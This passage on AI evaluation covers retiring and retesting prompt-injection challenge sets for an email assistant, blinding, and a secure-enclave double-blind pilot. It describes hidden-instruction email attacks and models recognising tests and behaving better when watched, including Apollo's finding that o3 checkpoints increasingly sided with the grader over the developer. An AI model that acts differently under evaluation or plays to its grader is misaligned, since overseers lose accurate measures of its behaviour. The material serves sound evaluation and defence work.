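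After a challenge is retired, passing it no longer counts as evidence of robustness, but earlier results and later failures still count. If the emails were fresh when the evaluator tested the June version, that version's certificate is still valid after the company reads them in July. If the September version follows a hidden instruction in a retired email, it has failed on an attack its engineers had every chance to study.

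### What a retired challenge is good for

Once a challenge set is retired, the evaluator can give the company everything, including the emails, the assistant's replies and the point at which each defence failed. Engineers need this detail to find the cause of a failure, and a pass or fail result alone does not include it.

The set can also become a regression test, which engineers run on every new version to check that old faults haven't come back. Exposure doesn't matter much here, because engineers only need to know whether these particular attacks still work. Successful attack emails from a post-hoc challenge are especially useful, since attackers found them by studying the assistant itself.

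Publication lets outsiders check the evaluator. The official SWE-bench project publishes records of how agents solved its tasks. CAISI notes that when someone discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's stored history, other people could use those records to judge how much this had affected the rankings. But publishing attack emails also helps criminals, so the company should have time to repair the assistant first, and the evaluator may have to keep the most dangerous emails private.

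### Retesting after a repair

Suppose 12 of the 300 emails worked, all of them variations on Nate's note. The company repairs the assistant and asks for a new certificate. The evaluator can choose from three kinds of email.

| Emails used in the retest | What a failure shows | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| The original 12 | The repair didn't work, or a later change undid it | These emails no longer work |
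| New variations on Nate's note | The repair was too narrow | The repair covers other versions of this trick |
| A new family of attack | The assistant still has a weakness, which may be old or may come from the repair | Some evidence that the assistant has become better at ignoring instructions in emails generally |

Each of the original emails needs several runs, because one that worked only 20% of the time before the repair would probably fail a single retest even if the repair did nothing.

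New variations of the email test whether the engineers blocked the trick or just its original wording. Someone who hasn't seen the repair should write them, or they may match whatever the new filter detects. A good result supports a claim about emails like Nate's, with a bound that depends on how varied the new emails are. It isn't evidence about instructions hidden in a calendar invitation.

A new family can also expose damage caused by the repair. Mu and colleagues added physical checks to their hand-written rules to catch disguised cyberattacks. Across the two fresh sets in that round, the rules' average score rose to 0.67. But one of those sets included worn pumps, a new fault that resembles an attack, and the revised rules classified every case as a cyberattack. A retest on known attacks would have shown only the improvement. For the same reason, the evaluator should check that the repaired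 assistant still handles ordinary mail, including genuine requests from colleagues in a hurry.

The company needs all three retests, but only fresh emails can support the new certificate. If the certificate covers attacks in general, the emails should come from several attack families, not just the one the repair addressed. The repaired assistant is a new version, so the evaluator has to freeze that version before the test starts.

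### Keeping up the supply

Retiring challenges uses up the supply quickly. An evaluator with 3,000 sealed emails can run ten tests of 300, which would last less than a year if the company released a version every month. Mu and colleagues could discard their sets because a simulator produced new cases on demand. A simulator can keep producing new examples of known types of event, but people still have to think of new types. The three new families in HydroJEV had to serve for six rounds.

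A replacement may not last long either. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, and later reported that the best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that rise may be real progress, but the public tasks alone can't show how much.

Some tests draw new questions from a regularly updated source, such as recent news articles, and publish the old questions as they are replaced. Sculley and colleagues say this helps public checking, but warn that material from the internet may already have leaked and that the difficulty can change from one edition to the next.

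Differences in difficulty matter when the evaluator wants to know whether the assistant is getting better. Suppose the June version fails on 6 of 300 emails, and the September version fails on 9 of 300 new ones. The assistant may have got worse, or the new emails may be harder. The evaluator can find out by also running the June version on the September emails. If it fails on 20 of them, the new emails are harder and the assistant has improved. Testing both versions on the same emails also gives a more precise comparison than testing each on its own set.

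This works only if the company has kept the June version in working order, with its original filters and settings, so the evaluator should make that a condition of the first certificate. In a post-hoc challenge, the evaluator must also account for what the attackers have learned. A team that spent two weeks on the June version will know where to start in September, as a criminal would, and may break the assistant faster even if it has improved. For a fair comparison, the evaluator can recruit new testers and randomly assign them to the two versions, with the same time and budget for each.

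## When does blinding protect an evaluation?

A company that has never seen the 300 emails can't write a filter rule for each one. Withholding them is an example of blinding, which means withholding information from a party when it could bias what that party does in an evaluation. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who got the drug and who got a dummy pill. An AI evaluation involves different parties, and the organisers have to decide what to withhold from each.

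| Who is blinded | To what | Bias this removes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The prompts and the scoring method | Building or tuning the system to fit the test | The prompts leak, or the developer guesses what kind they are |
| Evaluator | The model's weights | Little or none, but it protects the developer's property | The evaluator misses weaknesses that are easier to find from inside the model |
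| Scorer | Which system produced an answer | Favouring or penalising a particular system | The style of the answer gives the system away |
| Analyst | The result, while choices remain open | Choosing exclusions or stopping points that produce the hoped-for result | The analyst works out the result from other clues |
| System | That it is being tested | Behaving better in the test than in use | The model recognises the test |

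### The developer and the evaluator

An evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet sends the prompts to the developer's servers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that traditionally either the evaluator hands over the questions or the developer hands over the weights. Developers hardly ever hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received an advanced commercial model's weights so that a test could stay secret.

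Most evaluators therefore rely on contracts and on promises not to store prompts, which don't rule out an accidental leak into the training data.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E and R_M be the same things with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem if

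P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M

both contain something. For the email assistant, P_M ∩ R_E might contain the weights, and P_E ∩ R_M the 300 emails, because the company can't run its assistant on emails it doesn't have.

Owners have good reasons to hide a model's weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and details of its safeguards, which would help attackers. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that an owner may also want to hide which version it submitted, so that it can submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. A hash, as described earlier, would tie that identifier to a particular file.

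Evaluators may want to hide their scoring method as well as their prompts, because a developer who knows what counts as success can build a model to meet only that standard. Another reason to hide prompts about cyberattacks or weapons is that the prompts themselves may be dangerous.

Hiding the weights makes evaluation harder. An evaluator who can see the probabilities that a model gives to possible words needs fewer runs to get a precise result. Access to a version without safeguards also lets them measure the model's capabilities and how much the safeguards help. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that rigorous evaluation of the most dangerous systems probably requires looking inside them. It suggests that evaluators could work in a secure room, or run programs on a model's internals without being able to copy them.

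### Inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a computing environment that a chip seals off from the rest of the machine. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The company can load its model and the evaluator can load its prompts. The model then answers the prompts inside the enclave, and the two sides take out only the results they have agreed to release.

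Enclaves are meant to stop the owner of a rented computer from reading the customer's data, or from running a different program and sending back false results. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key, which it creates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

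The signing key makes attestation possible. An attestation is a signed report of the software that an enclave is running, and it works as follows:

1. **Measure:** as the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control.
2. **Sign:** the chip signs the list of hashes, along with a random number that the evaluator has just sent. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
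3. **Compare:** the evaluator checks the signature and compares each hash with the one they expect.
4. **Send:** if everything matches, the evaluator sends the prompts through an encrypted channel that only this enclave can read.

A matching hash shows that the enclave is running a particular file, but not what the file does. To learn what it does, the evaluator needs the source code and a way to link it to the hash. Developers can provide this link with a reproducible build, where anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same file. If the developer has substituted a different file, one honest person can expose this by compiling the code and reporting that the hashes differ.

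Attestation doesn't prove that the software is free of security holes. Outsiders also can't rebuild the chip's lowest-level software, because manufacturers don't publish that code. Trask and colleagues say the resulting protection fails only if the cloud provider and the chip maker work together, assuming the rest of the software is sound and the manufacturer's keys stay secret.

An enclave that hides a customer's data from a cloud provider doesn't automatically hide two customers' data from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate the solution with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, use attestation to check that the enclave is running it, and enter their balances. The program outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down.

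The millionaires can read the whole program, but a model's owner may not want to show an evaluator all the code that runs the model. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list includes operations such as adding two arrays of numbers and excludes anything that could send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can approve code without reading all of it because the hidden parts cannot leak the prompts.

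### The August 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and four other organisations announced what they called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier-class" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) carried out one test, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute carried out another. Former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched AVERI, a nonprofit, in January to promote outside audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

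AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed the prompts in that set. They were designed to elicit help with subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute wrote its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Both tests ran on Google's cloud, AVERI's on a machine with a single Nvidia H100 chip. According to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by the nonprofit OpenMined, its PySyft software handled how each side's files were submitted, approved and run. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers. Each side checks the attestation, uploads its files, and reviews the other's code. If the two sides need to make their code compatible,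 they can first exchange mock versions of the model and the prompts. The enclave runs code only after both sides have approved it, and they agree beforehand who will receive the results.

Only AVERI decrypted the prompts and Gemini's replies, and its staff graded them. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), but nobody published a safety score.

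In the 2026 pilot, both sides entrusted real secrets to the enclave. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI institute had tried the same approach in 2024 and shown that the software worked, but they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public dataset, so neither side had secrets to protect. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure they take from Nvidia, and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle.

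They also disclose three ways in which the pilot fell short of the design:

- **Unread code:** Gemini depended on some of Google's private code, and replacing it would have taken too much work. AVERI could neither inspect all of the code nor confirm that it used only approved functions. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
- **Builds that outsiders can't reproduce:** Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the hashes to expect. But each build needs private signing keys, so nobody else can compile the code and get the same file.
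- **Google's part in the checking:** Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter because Google owned both the model and the cloud. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider has little reason to conspire against its customers, but here the prompts were meant to be hidden from the provider itself. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is stronger than the evidence supports. It would be fairer to say that Google couldn't have seen them without deliberately subverting its own systems. That still improves on a promise not to store prompts, since an accidental leak into training data is probably the more common danger.

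The accounts of the pilot also come from its participants, and half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI accepts no cash from leading AI companies, but it does accept credits for using their models, including Google DeepMind's. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested that companies in larger schemes should pay for audits but not choose the auditor. Who pays for and chooses auditors will soon be a practical question, because an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits from 2028.

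### What the pilot leaves open

The pilot tested a way to keep secrets, so its success is little evidence of how good the prompts were. The prompts were fresh because they had never been run on a model, but that also meant nobody had seen how models respond to them. MLCommons obtained them under strict confidentiality and didn't share them widely even within its own working groups, so few people could notice a badly written prompt or one that any model would refuse.

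The pilot also didn't establish that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe. Without a published score, outsiders don't know whether the model did well. Even a good score would have covered only prompts similar to those in the test, not attacks adapted to the model. The pilot also used the cheapest model in a family from 2025. Larger models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues name enclaves that span several machines as the next step.

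The term "double-blind" can also mislead readers who know it from medicine. The pilot hid the prompts from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. But AVERI's staff tested only one model, so they knew whose replies they were grading, which would count as an unblinded assessment in a drug trial.

### Blinding the scorer

Medical researchers have measured what happens when assessors know which patients received the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio by 36%. Moustgaard and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared blinded trials with unblinded ones across 142 meta-analyses and found no average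 difference. Comparing assessors within the same trial is the more direct test, because separate trials differ in many other ways. But the later study covered far more trials, so the 36% shouldn't be treated as typical.

An evaluator can usually blind the scorer with little effort. Suppose two people read an email assistant's replies and decide whether each one gave away private information. Some replies will be borderline, such as one that mentions a meeting but not who will attend. A scorer who knows the reply came from the assistant of the company paying for the test may let it pass. To prevent this, the evaluator can mix in replies from rival assistants, remove the names and shuffle the order.

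A reply's style may reveal which system wrote it even after the system's name is removed, especially if the scorer is a language model. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 could pick out their own writing more often than chance. Models trained to recognise their own writing better also favoured it more. Removing names therefore doesn't fully blind a judge from the same developer.

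Using judges from several developers is a partial remedy. Google DeepMind did this in a test of factual accuracy, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. The judges were mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and the final score was the average of their verdicts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8, and GPT-5 scored 61.8. Averaging reduces the effect of a judge's bias towards its own model family but doesn't remove it, so publishing each judge's scores separately would help.

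Names are easier to hide from human judges. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, has them rate chatbots in blind tests, as reported in VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing*. Blinding removes the effect of a famous brand, but people may still prefer a fluent answer to a correct one.

### Blinding the analyst

After scoring, someone still has to decide which runs to exclude and how to combine the rest. Vaccaro's experiment showed that such choices can change the result. The evaluator can make them all in advance, but then has no good way to deal with surprises. Physicists have a method that leaves some choices open and hides the result until the analyst has made them.

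Klein and Roodman (2005) review this method in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*. In a common version, a computer adds a secret number to the measurement. The analyst can look for faulty instruments, compare methods and estimate the margin of error, but can't tell whether a correction brings the answer closer to the accepted value. Once the analysis is final, the computer removes the secret number, and the physicists publish the result, whatever it is.

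Blinding guards against a mistake that honest people easily make. Someone who gets an unexpected result tends to search for errors until the result looks right and then stop, so errors that push the result in the expected direction go unnoticed.

For the email assistant, the evaluator could label the June and September versions A and B so that the analyst comparing them doesn't know which is which. Suppose the mail server crashed during 14 of A's runs, and the plan didn't say how to handle such crashes. The analyst has to decide whether to repeat or drop those runs without knowing whether the choice favours the version that the company wants to sell. The analyst learns which version is A only after writing down the decision.

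Blinding fails if people can easily tell which version each label stands for. If the September version signs off its emails in a new way, anyone who reads the replies will recognize it. Blinding also doesn't fix a bad method, since an unbiased analyst can still apply the wrong formula to both A and B.

### Can a model be blinded?

Drug trials blind patients because people who know they are being treated may feel or act differently. Similarly, a language model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves better as a result, its score won't describe its behaviour in use.

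Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were which. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Both the people and the models did better on records of agents using tools than on ordinary chats, so tests of an agent such as an email assistant may be harder to disguise.

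Newer models appear to recognize tests more often. The Information reports that Anthropic found its Mythos model more often mentioned that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety documents, describes that model's evaluation awareness as much higher than before, with mixed evidence on how much it affected the results.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and a model that does notice may still behave as usual. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that evaluation awareness had only a limited effect on behaviour, which is a good reason not to dismiss test results just because a model can tell it is being tested.

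A small average effect could still matter for a claim about rare failures. Suppose the email assistant follows 1% of hidden instructions in ordinary use and 0.5% when it recognises a test. The difference is only half a percentage point, but the test understates the failure rate by half. An evaluator would need about 4,700 emails in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

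Training may also make models pay more attention to whoever is grading them. MINT Research describes an experiment in which Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training, then trained them further on invented documents to see whether they would follow the grader's wishes or the developer's when the two conflicted. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader 40% of the time and a later version 87%. This is one scenario in an unusual training run, so the size of the change may not carry over to commercial models. If the tendency carries over, a model that thinks a grader is watching will show the behaviour it expects the grader to reward.

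Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to examine the training run as well as the finished model. They would test the intermediate versions, read samples of the training data, and review what the developer did after each warning sign. A developer that repeatedly trains away worrying reasoning could end up with a model whose reasoning merely looks better. Evaluators might miss this if they tested only the finished model, but they could find it in a record of the training.

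The timing of a test is also hard to hide from an outside attacker. Singh had a language model play an attacker who wanted to wait until the evaluator had issued the certificate. The model got only unreliable hints, which pointed to a test in progress 80% of the time during the assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, it put the chance that the certificate had been issued at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. With meaningless hints, the figures were 14% and 49%. An evaluator who relies on keeping the timing secret therefore has to prevent even weak hints from leaking.

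The evaluator can make the email assistant's test more like ordinary use, for example by placing the attacks in inboxes of real correspondence, with the owners' permission. They can also count the runs in which the model's output mentions being tested and report the failure rate for those runs separately. These runs may differ from the rest in other ways, since the most artificial emails are both easier to recognise and easier to resist. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks doesn't show that the blinding worked.

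The evaluator shouldn't count every sign of suspicion as evaluation awareness. If the assistant says an email looks like an attempt to trick it, it is doing its job and might do the same with a real attack. The result is biased only if the assistant is more careful because it thinks the email is part of a test.

### What secrecy costs

A secret test can contain errors that outsiders can't find. For example, Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath private, and in June 2026 it published a correction that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Developers had been reporting FrontierMath scores for well over a year by then.

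An error may be a loose definition that most solvers would read correctly, so the figure doesn't mean that 42% of each earlier score was wrong. But if a third of the faulty problems had a wrong official answer, a model that solved everything correctly would have scored at most 86%. The problems are so difficult that few people could have spotted the mistakes even if the problems had been public, and secrecy reduced that number further.

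Publishing a test lets people with no connection to its owner look for errors, but it doesn't guarantee that someone will correct the test. SWE-bench Verified was public, and OpenAI took 18 months to report that many of its checks rejected working solutions. The owner of a secret test has to arrange for outsiders to check it. Before the run, the evaluator of the email assistant could have an independent expert label a sample of the emails without seeing the official labels, and investigate every disagreement. If errors turn up later, the evaluator should correct the old scores as well as the test.

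Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge what a test measured. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that even a rigorous evaluation can reveal little if the evaluator reports it selectively or unclearly. It proposes a standard form that covers who the auditor is, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance hosted by Canada's industry department (ISED), asks for enough detail for others to assess an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it.

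The pilot with Gemini meets only part of this standard. The technical report identifies the auditor, the model, the hardware and the types of harm, but not the number of prompts or the results. The confidentiality that protected the test therefore also left the public with almost no information about the model. Evaluators can usually publish these figures without revealing any prompts, though the developer can learn a little about the test from a score, as the previous section explained.

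A third drawback is that testers who don't know how a defence works may break it less often, as the attacks on MELON showed. A company that keeps its filters secret from testers would then get a higher but less useful score. Enclaves could make this worse if evaluators use them only with fixed sets of prompts, as AVERI did. In principle, an automated attack could run inside the enclave, with access to the weights but no way to copy them. A human team would need an approved channel for sending new emails and reading the replies over several weeks.

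### Where blinding helps, does nothing or does harm

Blinding helps when someone could use information to change the result but doesn't need it to do their work. The company doesn't need to see the 300 emails to build a good assistant, and it has a strong motive to prepare for them. A person who grades borderline replies doesn't need to know who wrote them.

Blinding achieves nothing if a party can't use the hidden information. A program that checks whether the assistant sent an email to a forbidden address gives the same verdict whoever built the assistant, so there is no reason to hide the builder's name from it. Blinding is also useless when the party already has the information. If the company found the test emails on a security forum last year, running them in a secure enclave won't make them unseen again.

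Blinding does harm when it withholds information that a party needs to do its job. Attackers need to know how the defence works if the certificate is meant to cover informed criminals. Reviewers need the prompts and the official answers to find mistakes in them. If the test is secret and the report is confidential, a buyer who sees only a pass has to trust both the auditor and the prompts.

Many of these conflicts are about timing, so the evaluator can resolve them by deciding when each party learns what. An independent reviewer can check the emails before the test under a promise of confidentiality. After submitting the grades, the scorer can learn which system wrote each reply. Once the evaluator has retired the set, the company can receive the emails, and outsiders can receive them later. The weights are an exception. They may stay valuable for as long as the company sells the model, so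 an enclave is more useful for them than a release date.
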